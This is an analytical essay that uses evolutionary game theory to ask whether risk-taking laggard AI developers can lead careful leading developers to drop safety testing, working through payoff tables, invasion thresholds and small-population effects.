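# Whether risk-taking laggards can erode safety norms held by leading AI developers

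## The question, the race game and the terms

An AI race is a contest between companies, or between countries, to be first with a more capable AI system. Precautions slow a contestant down. Testing a model for dangerous abilities before release takes weeks, and so does fixing a fault before launch. A rival that skips these steps can use those weeks to get ahead. People who study AI governance have worried for years that this pressure erodes safety across the whole industry. A narrower worry concerns a minority of developers. Suppose five developers build similar systems. Four run a full set of safety tests before every release, and the fifth, some months behind, skips the tests to catch up. Can the fifth developer's conduct lead the other four to stop testing?

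The four are leaders here and the fifth is a laggard. Both words describe a developer's position in the race at a given moment, regardless of how careful it is, and a leader and a laggard may change places within a year. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical model of two firms that choose how fast to advance, defines the roles by a gap G, so that the leader has capability A and the follower A − G. The four also share a cautious convention, provided that each of them does well by taking precautions as long as the others do. If each would earn more by skipping the tests whatever the others did, they would share only a habit, which could break down even without a laggard.

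Caution could erode by *imitation*, *matching* or *displacement*. In imitation, the leaders see the laggard doing well, conclude that the tests achieve little, and give them up. In matching, the leaders still think the tests are worth having but drop some of them for fear of losing their place. In displacement, the leaders keep their policy but lose customers and investors to the laggard until they shrink or close.

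Imitation and matching are easy to confuse, but they call for different remedies. A leader that imitates has changed its opinion of the tests, whereas one that matches would resume them if its rival did, so an agreement between the two developers might be enough. In *Why Do Firms Imitate Each Other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) sorted theories of business imitation in much the same way, into those where firms follow others that seem better informed and those where firms copy to keep level with a rival.

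Displacement can happen without copying. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, treated the economic system as a mechanism that selects among firms, whatever the people running them intend. In the passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023), firms with positive profits survive and only "those who suffer losses disappear". A careful leader that earns less than a careless laggard therefore stays in business if it still turns a profit. Selection also need not make an industry uniform. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou, in *Competition or Imitation?*, contrast a school of thought in which organisations become alike by copying what seems legitimate with another in which competition makes them more different.

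A careless laggard can also make the world more dangerous without changing how any leader behaves. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year and a careless one has a 10% chance. With five careful developers, the probability of at least one accident is about 5%. If a careless developer replaces one of them, the probability nearly triples to about 13.5%, even though the other four have kept their safety norms. A rise in total risk is therefore poor evidence that leaders have become less cautious.

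### The race game

Much of the evolutionary work on AI races builds on one game, which Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) presented in *To regulate or not*. They designed it because data on the race were scarce and a model could at least show which outcomes follow from which assumptions.

Two developers race to complete W development steps each. In every round, each developer chooses to play Safe or Unsafe. Safe means taking precautions, at a cost c, and moving at speed 1. Unsafe means skipping the precautions, avoiding their cost, and moving at a speed s greater than 1, so a developer that always plays Unsafe needs only W/s rounds. The developers share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize B, which is far larger than b, and developers that finish together split it. In the version in *Evolutionary game theory*, a short survey of this research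 by Han (2023), the race ends at random, after W rounds on average.

Skipping precautions carries two dangers. In each round, outsiders may find out the Unsafe developer with probability p_fo, in which case nobody uses its product and it earns nothing for that round. A disaster may also wipe out everything it has gained. The probability of disaster is p_r for a developer that plays Unsafe in every round, half that if it does so in half the rounds, and zero if it never does.

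The table shows what a developer earns if it and its rival each stick to one action throughout. The middle columns give the income from a single round. The last two give the average income per round over the whole race, after accounting for the prize and the chance of disaster. The numbers use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, p_fo = 0.1, p_r = 0.6, B = 10,000 and W = 100, all of which are values that Han and colleagues tried.

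| Own action / rival's action | Income in one round | Value | Average over the race | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / Safe | b/2 − c | 1.00 | income + B/(2W) | 51.0 |
| Safe / Unsafe | (1 − p_fo)·b/(s + 1) + p_fo·b − c | 0.84 | income only | 0.84 |
| Unsafe / Safe | (1 − p_fo)·sb/(s + 1) | 2.16 | (1 − p_r)·(income + sB/W) | 60.9 |
| Unsafe / Unsafe | (1 − p_fo²)·b/2 | 1.98 | (1 − p_r)·(income + sB/(2W)) | 30.8 |

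Two Safe developers split the market, pay the safety cost, finish together and halve the prize. A Safe developer with an Unsafe rival is slower, so it wins no prize and gets the smaller share of the market, though it gets the whole market in rounds when outsiders catch the rival. The Unsafe rival gets the larger share when it isn't caught, pays no safety cost and wins the whole prize. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which uses the same game, explains why B is multiplied by s: the faster developer finishes in W/s rounds, so the same prize is worth more per round. Two Unsafe developers also finish together. Each gets half the market if neither is caught, all of it if outsiders catch only the other, and nothing if it is caught itself.

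With these numbers, the prize outweighs everything else, and a developer earns more by being Unsafe whatever its rival does. Against a Safe rival it gets 60.9 rather than 51.0, and against an Unsafe rival 30.8 rather than 0.84. Yet two Unsafe developers get only 30.8 each, when both would get 51.0 if they were Safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and no cautious convention can exist in it. If the disaster probability p_r rises to 0.9, an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one averages only 15.2, compared with the 51.0 it would earn by being Safe. Against an Unsafe rival, it still does better by being Unsafe, earning 7.7 rather than 0.84. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does, so a cautious convention can exist.

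The longer the race, the less the prize matters. Over 100 rounds, a prize of 10,000 averages 100 per round, compared with a market worth 4 per round. Han and colleagues call this the early regime. Over a million rounds, the same prize averages 0.01 per round, so income earned during the race matters far more, and the race is in the late regime.

Disaster in this game is a private risk. An Unsafe developer that suffers one loses its own winnings, but its Safe rival loses nothing. Much of the public concern about AI is about shared risk, where one developer's accident harms all developers. Han and colleagues also studied a version in which the Safe rival loses a fraction γ of its payoff in a disaster, from nothing (γ = 0) to everything (γ = 1). This made little difference in the early regime, probably because a Safe developer that has lost the race earns only 0.84 per round, as the table shows,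 and so has little to lose. Even with γ = 1, the payoffs don't include harm to people outside the race.

The baseline also has no developer that becomes careless because it is behind. Both developers start level, and one falls behind only by choosing Safe while the other chooses Unsafe. Later work fills this gap, including *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), which recorded how people's choices shift with their position in the race.

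### Copying, invasion and stability

A payoff table shows what each action earns, and a further rule has to say how developers move from one action to another. Han and colleagues imagine a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and run the race. From time to time a developer A, with average payoff f_A, looks at another developer B, with average payoff f_B, and copies B's strategy with probability

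p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))).

This is the Fermi rule, and β measures how strongly payoffs govern copying. At β = 0, the developer copies its rival with probability 1/2, whatever their payoffs. As β grows, that probability approaches 1 if the rival has a higher payoff and 0 if it has a lower one. In the example above with p_r = 0.6, when nearly every developer is Safe, a Safe developer earns about 51.0 and a lone Unsafe one about 60.9. With β = 0.1, a value that Han and colleagues often use, a Safe developer that compares itself with the Unsafe one switches with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.99)), or about 0.73. An Unsafe developer that compares itself with a Safe one switches with probability 0.27, even though switching lowers its payoff.

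Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took the formula from physics, where β is the inverse of temperature. They wanted the model to include copying errors, which average out in a large population but can decide the outcome in a small one. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), another evolutionary model of AI safety, uses the same rule to update its population.

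Copying alone can never bring back a strategy that nobody uses, so the models add occasional random changes, in which a developer tries a strategy regardless of payoffs. Han and colleagues make these changes so rare that the population settles on a single strategy before the next one occurs. They report the share of time, over the long run, that the population spends all Safe, all Unsafe, or all on a conditional strategy that begins Safe and then repeats the rival's last move.

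The remaining terms are easiest to understand in a smaller game. The payoffs below are invented, and each goes to the developer whose action labels the row.

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 6 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 4 | 3 |

As in the race with p_r = 0.9, each developer does best by doing what its rival does, and both prefer to be Safe together. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part.

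A rare strategy *invades* when its users earn more than the majority, so others copy them and it spreads. In a large, almost entirely Safe population, an Unsafe newcomer earns about 4 while the others earn about 6, so Unsafe cannot invade and Safe is *evolutionarily stable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines a strategy as evolutionarily stable if it earns more against itself than any alternative earns against it. If an alternative ties, the strategy must earn more against that alternative than the alternative earns against itself.

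This stability holds only while the share of Unsafe developers, q, is small enough. Safe earns 6(1 − q) on average, and Unsafe earns 4(1 − q) + 3q. The two are equal at q = 2/5, the *invasion threshold*. The Unsafe minority shrinks below this threshold, but above it Unsafe earns more than Safe and keeps spreading.

Unsafe is evolutionarily stable too, since a lone Safe developer among Unsafe ones earns 0 against their 3. When two states are stable, *risk dominance* is the usual way to judge which one a population is more likely to end up in over the long run, given random changes. If half the population plays each strategy, Safe earns 3 on average and Unsafe earns 3.5, so Unsafe is risk-dominant, even though everyone would be better off if all were Safe. In large populations, as Han and colleagues note, this means that a single Unsafe newcomer is more likely to take over a Safe population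 than a single Safe newcomer is to take over an Unsafe one.

When each of the five developers meets the other four, a lone Unsafe developer has an average payoff of 4, and the Safe ones average 4.5. With two Unsafe developers, the Unsafe pair average 3.75 and the Safe ones 3. If developers copy only strategies with higher payoffs, the Safe convention therefore survives one Unsafe developer but not two. Under the Fermi rule, they sometimes copy a strategy with a lower payoff by mistake. With β = 1 and no further random changes, the takeover formula in Traulsen and colleagues gives a lone Unsafe developer about a 28% chance of converting the other four, and a lone Safe developer among four Unsafe ones about a 0.1% chance. The 28% is higher than the 20% that blind copying would give. This is consistent with Safe being evolutionarily stable, because evolutionary stability guarantees protection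 only against very small minorities in large populations, and one firm in five is not a very small minority.

### What "evolution" means for a handful of firms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that "evolution" in these models often means cultural change, a shift in beliefs and norms over time. In the race game, it most naturally represents managers who look at a rival's results and revise their own policy, so the Fermi rule is a model of imitation. In the Moran process, one member of the population dies and a copy of a successful one replaces it, which is closer to displacement. Traulsen and colleagues show that the two processes coincide exactly when payoffs have only a weak influence. A finding that Unsafe spreads may therefore be consistent with both imitation and displacement, and the mathematics can't be used to tell which occurred. Matching differs from both because it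 is a deliberate reply to a particular rival, and these models capture it only when they include strategies that respond to what the rival just did.

A developer that copies another also presumes that what benefits the other will benefit it, which is doubtful when one is a leader and the other a laggard. A firm with little market share may gain a lot by skipping tests, while a firm with many large customers has more to lose. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies this problem in general terms. It distinguishes outward-looking rules, under which players copy whoever earns most, from inward-looking rules, under which a player considers how a change would affect its own payoff. It proves that in a population of unequal players, outward-looking rules put an upper limit on the rate of cooperation, and that inward-looking rules can exceed it. The worked example is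 a game of contributions to a common fund, so the result does not apply directly to AI races. But it gives some reason to suspect that models built on copying make caution look more fragile than it would be among firms that consider their own payoffs.

The group's small size is a further problem, because a long-run share of time is an average over a great many switches, and five companies may make only a few before the race is over. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares the evolutionary predictions with language models' choices in a race game, draws the same distinction between how common each strategy becomes under selection, which the theory predicts, and what a single player decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a harsher objection to evolutionary explanations of social life, that a modeller can get nearly any result by adjusting the rule of change and the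 starting point. Answering it requires evidence that firms revise their policies in roughly the way the rule assumes.

Developers in the race game surely differ from real firms in one respect. They compare average payoffs, which already include the chance of disaster, while real firms see only what has happened so far. At p_r = 0.9, an Unsafe developer that races a Safe one averages 15.2 per round, and in the model its Safe rivals have no reason to envy it. But that average combines the nine races in ten that end in disaster and pay nothing with the one in ten that escapes disaster and pays 152 per round. A real leader that looks at its Unsafe rival before any disaster sees it earning 152 per round.

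## When an unsafe minority can spread through a cautious population

In the early regime, income along the way is small beside the prize, and leaving it out reduces the race to a single number. Suppose that every developer in a large population either always plays Safe or always plays Unsafe. Count payoffs in units of B/W, the prize divided by the number of rounds a Safe developer needs to finish. Two Safe developers finish together and earn 1/2 each. An Unsafe developer that races a Safe one takes the whole prize, gets it s times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − p_r. On average it earns

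q = (1 − p_r)s,

and its Safe rival earns nothing. Two Unsafe developers split the prize and earn q/2 each. (In the stag hunt above, q was the share of Unsafe developers. That share is x from here on.)

| | Rival Safe | Rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | q | q/2 |

The simplification loses little accuracy. With s = 1.5 and p_r = 0.6, an Unsafe developer facing a Safe one earns 0.6 units, or 60 per round when B/W is 100, compared with 60.9 in the previous section's full calculation.

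### From payoffs to cut-offs

Developers as a group do better when all are Safe if 1/2 > q/2, which means q < 1. Substituting for q and rearranging gives

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

This only compares two uniform populations. Whether a Safe population can keep out an Unsafe newcomer is a different matter. The newcomer meets almost nobody but Safe developers, so it earns q, while they earn 1/2 from racing each other. Safe resists the newcomer if q < 1/2, or

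p_r > 1 − 1/(2s).

For risk dominance, let half the population play each strategy. Safe developers then average 1/4, since half their races pay 1/2 and the other half pay nothing. Unsafe developers average 3q/4. Safe is therefore risk-dominant if q < 1/3, or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

The invasion threshold comes from the same comparison with a general share x of Unsafe developers. Safe earns (1 − x)/2 on average, and Unsafe earns q(1 − x) + qx/2. Setting the two equal and solving for x gives

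x* = (1 − 2q)/(1 − q).

Han and colleagues state the conditions for safety to be collectively better and for risk dominance, and Cimpeanu and colleagues repeat both. The condition for resisting a rare invader and the formula for x* follow from their payoffs, but neither group reports them.

At s = 1.5, a speed that Han and colleagues often use, the cut-offs are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.78. Putting back the market income and safety costs from the earlier race table changes the cut-offs only to 0.34, 0.66 and 0.77.

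| Disaster probability p_r | q | Invasion threshold x* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.600 | none: any minority spreads |
| 0.70 | 0.450 | 18% |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 0.300 | 57% |
| 0.90 | 0.150 | 82% |

Whether a careless minority can break down caution therefore depends sharply on p_r. At 0.6, a Safe developer gains by switching to Unsafe whatever the others do, so there is no cautious convention. At 0.7, the convention exists but breaks down once about a fifth of developers are Unsafe. At 0.9, it can recover even when most developers are Unsafe.

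The cut-off probability, 1 − 1/(2s), is always above one half because s is greater than 1. A cautious population can therefore resist even one defector only if a developer that skips its precautions is more likely than not to lose everything. The cut-off is this high because two Safe developers split the prize, while a developer that is even slightly faster takes all of it, so a tiny gain in speed doubles the winnings. A larger gain raises the cut-off further, to 0.9 at s = 5, because the faster developer also earns its prize in less time.

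Because the risk is private, a disaster that mainly hurts the public does nothing to stop others from copying the developer that caused it.

Unsafe is stable at any p_r below 1, because a lone Safe developer in an Unsafe population loses every race and earns nothing, while the others earn q/2. Once the whole population is Unsafe, copying won't restore caution unless enough developers return to Safe at about the same time.

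### How a stable convention can still be lost

At p_r = 0.7, an Unsafe minority below 18% earns less than the majority and tends to shrink. But a run of copying mistakes can push it above 18%, where it earns more than the majority.

A strategy's *fixation probability* is the chance that it takes over the whole population after starting with a single newcomer. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), compare this probability with 1/N, where N is the size of the population. The probability would be 1/N if payoffs had no influence, since every member's strategy would then be equally likely to take over.

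*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) gives a formula for the fixation probability under the Fermi rule. With 100 developers, p_r = 0.7, and values that Han and colleagues use (β = 0.1 and B/W = 100), a lone Unsafe developer has about a 1 in 700 chance of converting everyone. A lone Safe developer in an Unsafe population has a chance of less than 1 in 10^40, because Safe doesn't have the higher payoff until 82% of developers adopt it.

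Suppose one developer a year tries the other strategy at random. The cautious convention would last about 700 years on average, and the careless one that replaced it would last practically forever. Over a long enough time, the population is nearly always Unsafe, even though the cautious convention is evolutionarily stable and almost every challenge to it fails. The long-run average depends on which of the two states is easier to leave. In a large population, that depends on whether x* is above or below one half, which is the condition for risk dominance. Traulsen and Hauert show that this result holds for any β under the Fermi rule.

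*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* contains a similar result from a different game, in which developers give up some of their payoff to follow a shared norm and everyone in a group risks a loss if too few comply. For some parameter values, a mixture of compliant and non-compliant developers is stable, yet the population spends most of its time near the state where nobody complies.

The race to build advanced AI may be over in a few decades or less, far sooner than those 700 years. For a large industry over a period that short, the invasion threshold is probably a better guide than risk dominance.

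### The published regions

Han and colleagues use the collective condition and the risk-dominance condition to divide all combinations of speed and risk into three regions.

| Region | Condition | At s = 1.5 | Better for developers | Favoured by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, compliance zone | p_r > 1 − 1/(3s) | above 0.78 | Safe | Safe |
| II, dilemma zone | between the two | 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe | Unsafe |
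| III, innovation zone | p_r < 1 − 1/s | below 0.33 | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Simulations of 100 developers match the formulas. At p_r = 0.9, the developers are all Safe or all conditionally Safe most of the time, while at 0.6 they are mostly all Unsafe. The paper concludes that only region II needs regulation, because developers in region I are careful anyway and careful development in region III would leave them worse off.

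Region II, however, covers two different situations. When p_r is below 1 − 1/(2s), which accounts for three quarters of the region's range for any s, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a single Unsafe developer is enough to start the collapse. A regulator would then have to change what developers earn, and keep doing so. When p_r is above 1 − 1/(2s), a cautious convention can withstand small Unsafe minorities, though Unsafe behaviour still prevails in the long run. In that case, it might be enough for a regulator to bring the share of Unsafe developers below the threshold once and then guard against relapse.

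The name "innovation zone" may also be misleading, because "better" in the table means better for the developers alone. If harm to the public also counted, safety would become preferable at lower values of p_r. The dilemma zone would then grow and the innovation zone would shrink, since developers would still copy the same strategies.

### Five firms instead of a hundred

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so one firm's choice noticeably changes what the others earn. Here, each of the five developers from the opening example races each of the others one-on-one. The table gives the average payoff per race, in units of B/W, with s = 1.5.

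| Unsafe firms | A Safe firm earns | An Unsafe firm earns at p_r = 0.7 | at p_r = 0.8 | at p_r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.450 | 0.300 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.394 | 0.263 | 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.225 | 0.113 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.281 | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| 5 | – | 0.225 | 0.150 | 0.075 |

A lone Unsafe firm races only against Safe firms, so it earns q. Each of its four Safe rivals earns nothing from racing it, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.375. The Unsafe firm therefore does better whenever q is more than 0.375, and a Safe population resists it only if p_r is above 0.75. In a large population, the cut-off for p_r was 0.67.

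In smaller groups, p_r must be higher to stop unsafe behavior from spreading. It must exceed 0.70 with ten firms and 0.83 with three. With two firms, no value is high enough, because the Safe firm's only rival is the unsafe firm, which beats it.

At p_r = 0.7 the lone Unsafe firm earns 0.45, down from 0.5. It looks successful only because it has pulled the others down further, to 0.375. Biologists call this *spite*, which Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, define as the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. They note that the standard equations for large populations rule it out. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, extended evolutionary stability to small groups. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, applied Schaffer's version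 to small sets of players such as neighbouring countries. They found that evolutionarily stable players choose fighting over a peaceful settlement more often than players in an ordinary equilibrium do.

At p_r = 0.7, a firm that cares about its own payoff rather than its rank would not be the first to go Unsafe, but it would follow another firm that did. Once one firm has switched, a second raises its payoff from 0.375 to 0.394 by switching too, and the third and fourth gain even more. A single careless firm, whatever its reasons, can therefore lead all the others to switch, even if none of them copies it out of envy or by mistake. Above a p_r of about 0.71, the first defector's conduct can spread only through firms that compare themselves with it.

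Copying mistakes are also far more likely to matter when there are few firms. At p_r = 0.8, a lone Unsafe firm does worse than its four Safe rivals, but if one of them copies it by mistake, the two Unsafe firms do slightly better than the remaining Safe ones. With the same β and B/W as before, the lone Unsafe firm has about a 17% chance of converting all four rivals, while a lone Safe firm among four Unsafe ones has about a 2% chance. In a population of 100, the Unsafe newcomer's chance would be effectively zero. With five firms, the two takeovers become equally likely at a p_r of about 0.85, instead of 0.78.

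### The one-third rule

Nowak and colleagues argue that a strategy in a finite population should count as evolutionarily stable only if it resists both invasion and replacement. A newcomer must earn less than the majority, and its chance of taking over a population of size N must be below 1/N. In a large population where payoffs only weakly influence copying, that chance is above 1/N if the newcomer's invasion threshold is below one third. Traulsen and Hauert explain that the threshold is one third because an invader meets its own kind about a third of the time, on average, over the course of an invasion, so its prospects depend on how well it does in a population with that mix.

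In the race with s = 1.5, the threshold reaches one third at p_r of about 0.73. So when p_r is between 0.67 and 0.73, a lone Unsafe developer starts at a disadvantage but still has a better chance of taking over than if payoffs didn't matter. Under the exact conditions for five firms, which are stricter, Safe resists invasion when p_r is above 0.75, as before, but resists replacement only when p_r is above about 0.81.

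The one-third rule holds for many models of how strategies spread, according to *Universality of weak selection* (2010), but it assumes that payoffs have little influence. In Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is large enough to give them a great deal. At p_r = 0.7, the rule would give a lone Unsafe developer among 100 a better than 1 in 100 chance of taking over, whereas the calculation above gave 1 in 700. When payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread, the condition for stability in a finite population becomes the same as in an infinite one, according to *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014). The rule can also break down when the number of players changes, as it does in an industry that new firms keep entering, according to *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016). The cut-off of 0.73 is best read as a sign that evolutionary stability can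 overstate how secure a convention is.

### When everyone is in the same race

So far, firms have raced in pairs. Han and colleagues also let N developers, chosen from a larger population, compete for a single prize. The condition for safety to be collectively better doesn't change, but the condition for it to be risk-dominant becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N·H_N·s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

For two developers, this is the same as the earlier formula. With s = 1.5, the cut-off rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.94 for five, and it approaches 1 as N grows. Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, which then wins.

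If those five were the whole industry, caution would be weaker still. A firm that expected the other four to stay Safe would also stay Safe if p_r were above about 0.87, because going Unsafe would mean giving up a one-fifth share of the prize for a small chance at all of it. But once one firm went Unsafe, the four Safe firms would have no chance at the prize, and following could only improve their odds. Their only reason to stay Safe would be the income earned along the way, which is small in the early regime.

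*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* also finds that smaller groups favour cooperation, because each member's choice has more effect on whether the group succeeds. Group size here means the number of contestants in each race. The finding that caution is harder to defend among five firms than among a hundred instead concerns the size of the whole population of firms that copy one another. Among frontier developers, the same few firms are probably both the contestants and the population.

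### How far the assumptions hold

The formulas give every developer the same s and the same p_r. Suppose skipping tests would multiply one firm's speed by 2 but another's by only 1.2. At p_r = 0.7, the first firm earns 0.6 by being Unsafe against a Safe rival, which is more than it would earn by being Safe. The second would earn only 0.36 and be worse off. If the second copies the first because the first is doing well, it makes a mistake that a model with identical firms cannot represent. *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (2020) notes that populations whose members differ in this way have received less attention, and that slight changes in payoffs can greatly promote cooperation among imitators. A single threshold for the whole industry is therefore a rough idealisation, even before accounting for some firms starting behind others.

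Nobody knows p_r, and the results are very sensitive to it. The invasion threshold climbs from zero to 50% as p_r rises from 0.67 to 0.78. If the true value is 0.8 but developers act as if it were 0.7, a safe convention that could have survived with 57% of developers unsafe collapses when only 18% are. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that neither the risk nor the gain in speed is easy to estimate in advance, especially early in a technology's development, when there are few data. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, perceived risk explicitly drives behaviour, and cooperation may fail if people underestimate the danger. Firms that have seen only results from before the first disaster may act as if p_r were zero, in which case an unsafe minority of any size can spread.

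The model also includes only two pure strategies. Adding the conditional strategy doesn't change the boundaries of the three regions in the early regime. Fernández Domingos and Han added a fourth strategy, which starts Unsafe and then copies its rival. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, which reconstructs their model, the most common strategy is Always Unsafe at a maximum risk of 0.1, the new strategy at 0.6, and the conditionally Safe one at 0.9. Two developers that both use the new strategy stay Unsafe throughout, so the observable behavior at each level of risk is much the same as with two strategies.

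Partial carelessness is a more serious omission, because a developer that is rarely Unsafe runs little risk of disaster. In a race of 100 steps with p_r = 0.9, Always Safe looks very secure. Yet a developer that skips precautions in only two rounds finishes one round ahead of a Safe rival and wins the whole prize. Its risk of disaster is less than 2%, so it earns about 0.99 instead of 0.5. Its rivals then have the same reason to skip a few more rounds than it did, and as long as developers don't respond to each other's moves, nothing stops this before all of them are fully Unsafe. The high threshold at p_r = 0.9 therefore protects against developers that abandon safety altogether, but not against those that skip a few precautions. The example depends heavily on the rule that finishing one round early wins everything, and real markets seldom reward a lead of a few days so generously. Still,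 developers are surely more easily tempted to skip one test than to skip them all.

Spite arises here because firms are assumed to copy those that earn more, and economists have studied what happens without that assumption. *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) considers firms that make an identical product and choose how much of it to produce. If each copies whichever firm earned most in the previous period, they end up producing more, and earning less, than if each chose its own best reply to the others' output. The cause is the same as among the five AI firms: a firm that overproduces hurts its rivals more than itself, so it earns more than they do and is copied. Ding and colleagues also let firms switch between the two rules according to which has earned more. In the long run, all the firms may be copying or all may be choosing best replies, and one mistaken change of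 rule can tip them from copying to best replies. They report that laboratory experiments often find both kinds of behaviour side by side. For five AI developers, this leaves the outcome open when p_r is between about 0.71 and 0.75, because in that range a lone Unsafe firm's conduct spreads if firms copy but not if they choose best replies.

Real decisions may also be much noisier than the formulas imply. When Fernández Domingos and Han fitted their model to people's choices in an experimental race, the best match had β = 0.01 and a 5% rate of random changes, compared with β = 2 and 2% in their reference case. With that much noise, a population keeps moving among mixtures of strategies instead of settling on one. A cut-off such as 0.67 or 0.78 then marks a point in a gradual shift from mostly Unsafe to mostly Safe behaviour, and a developer's caution at any given moment is weak evidence of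 which side of the cut-off the industry is on.

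## When the unsafe developer is the one behind

In the races described so far, both developers start level, and one that goes Unsafe gives up the half of the prize it would have won by staying Safe. A developer that is already behind may not have that share to lose.

In an invented example, a leader has 100 steps left to the goal and plays Safe, so it needs 100 rounds. A laggard with 140 steps left needs 140 rounds if it also plays Safe, so it loses. If it plays Unsafe, at s = 1.5 steps per round, it needs about 93 rounds and overtakes the leader. A laggard with 160 steps left needs about 107 rounds even if it plays Unsafe, so it loses either way.

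An Unsafe laggard overtakes a Safe leader if it has less than s times as far to go as the leader, which here means fewer than 150 steps. If both developers start out Safe, the laggard with 140 steps left can overtake only if it switches to Unsafe before 20 rounds have passed, because after that the leader is too close to the goal.

If payoffs are only shares of the prize, with no market income or bonus for finishing early, the laggard with 140 steps left gets nothing if it is Safe and 1 − p_r on average if it is Unsafe. It therefore gains from being Unsafe at any p_r below 1. Adding back the market income and safety costs from the first race table lowers that cut-off only to about 0.99. In a large population of equals, a p_r above 0.67 was enough to make a lone Unsafe developer worse off, so a private risk that restrains equals does almost nothing to restrain this laggard.

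The laggard with 160 steps left can't win the prize, so only market income matters to it. Against a Safe leader, it earns 1.00 per round by being Safe and 2.16 by being Unsafe if it avoids disaster. It prefers to be Safe when p_r is above about 0.54.

The gap also determines how much risk a laggard must take. To finish within 99 rounds, a laggard 2 steps behind the leader needs only 6 Unsafe rounds, while one 40 steps behind needs 82.

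### What matching is worth to the leader

The leader now has to decide whether to keep its precautions or match the laggard's risk-taking. Suppose any disaster would come at the finish, when the winner deploys its system. The value of matching the laggard then depends on what happens to the prize.

The laggard's disaster might destroy the prize, for instance by leading governments to ban the technology. If it would, a Safe leader gets nothing whether or not the laggard has a disaster. A leader that goes Unsafe throughout finishes in 67 rounds and gets 1 − p_r on average. At any p_r below 1, the leader does better by matching the laggard than by staying Safe, so private risk no longer restrains the leader either. Han and colleagues make a similar assumption in their game, where a Safe developer with an Unsafe rival gets none of the prize even if the rival suffers a disaster.

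Alternatively, the leader might win the prize after the careless developer fails, because customers turn to the careful one. A Safe leader then gets p_r on average. Going Unsafe throughout changes its payoff by (1 − p_r) − p_r = 1 − 2p_r, so the leader gains only if p_r is below one half.

But the leader doesn't have to give up all its precautions. It needs only 14 Unsafe rounds to finish in 93 rounds, just ahead of the laggard, and so few Unsafe rounds carry little risk.

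| Leader's conduct | Rounds needed | p_r = 0.7, disaster destroys prize | p_r = 0.7, leader inherits prize | p_r = 0.9, disaster destroys prize | p_r = 0.9, leader inherits prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe throughout | 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe in 14 rounds | 93 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Unsafe throughout | 67 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If p_r is below about 0.87, this partial matching benefits even a leader that would inherit the prize. The leader can also wait before deciding, since 79 Safe rounds followed by 14 Unsafe ones are still enough.

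The leader must drop more of its precautions when the laggard is closer. Two Unsafe rounds are enough to stay ahead of a laggard with 149 steps left, but the leader must be Unsafe in 54 of 73 rounds to stay ahead of one with 110 steps left.

What happens to the prize after a disaster also matters when developers are evenly matched. An Unsafe population was stable at any p_r below 1 because a lone Safe developer lost every race. If a developer instead inherited the prize whenever its rival had a disaster, then with s = 1.5 a lone Safe developer would earn more than the Unsafe majority once p_r exceeded about 0.54, and developers could switch back to Safe one at a time. The more realistic assumption probably depends on the kind of accident. A faulty product may send customers to a more careful company, while an accident that kills many people could close the market to everyone.

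### Why leaders have little to copy

If developers copy only those that earn more, a leader has no reason to copy a laggard that stays behind. With p_r = 0.7, an Unsafe laggard with 160 steps left earns an average of about 0.65 per round over the 100 rounds of the race, while the Safe leader earns about 101. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, a leader that compares itself with this laggard copies it with a probability of about 1 in 22,000.

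The laggard, by contrast, would almost certainly copy the leader and become Safe. This would be a fortunate mistake, because the leader won thanks to its head start, and its caution only slowed it down. A rule that compares payoffs can't separate the effect of a developer's policy from the effect of its position.

Carelessness may be unattractive even when it lets the laggard overtake the leader. At p_r = 0.7, the laggard with 140 steps left averages 0.3 of the prize. The leader averages nothing if the laggard's disaster destroys the prize, which gives it a reason to copy the laggard. But if the leader inherits the prize after a disaster, it averages 0.7 and has no reason to copy the laggard, unless it judges by a single race in which the laggard was lucky.

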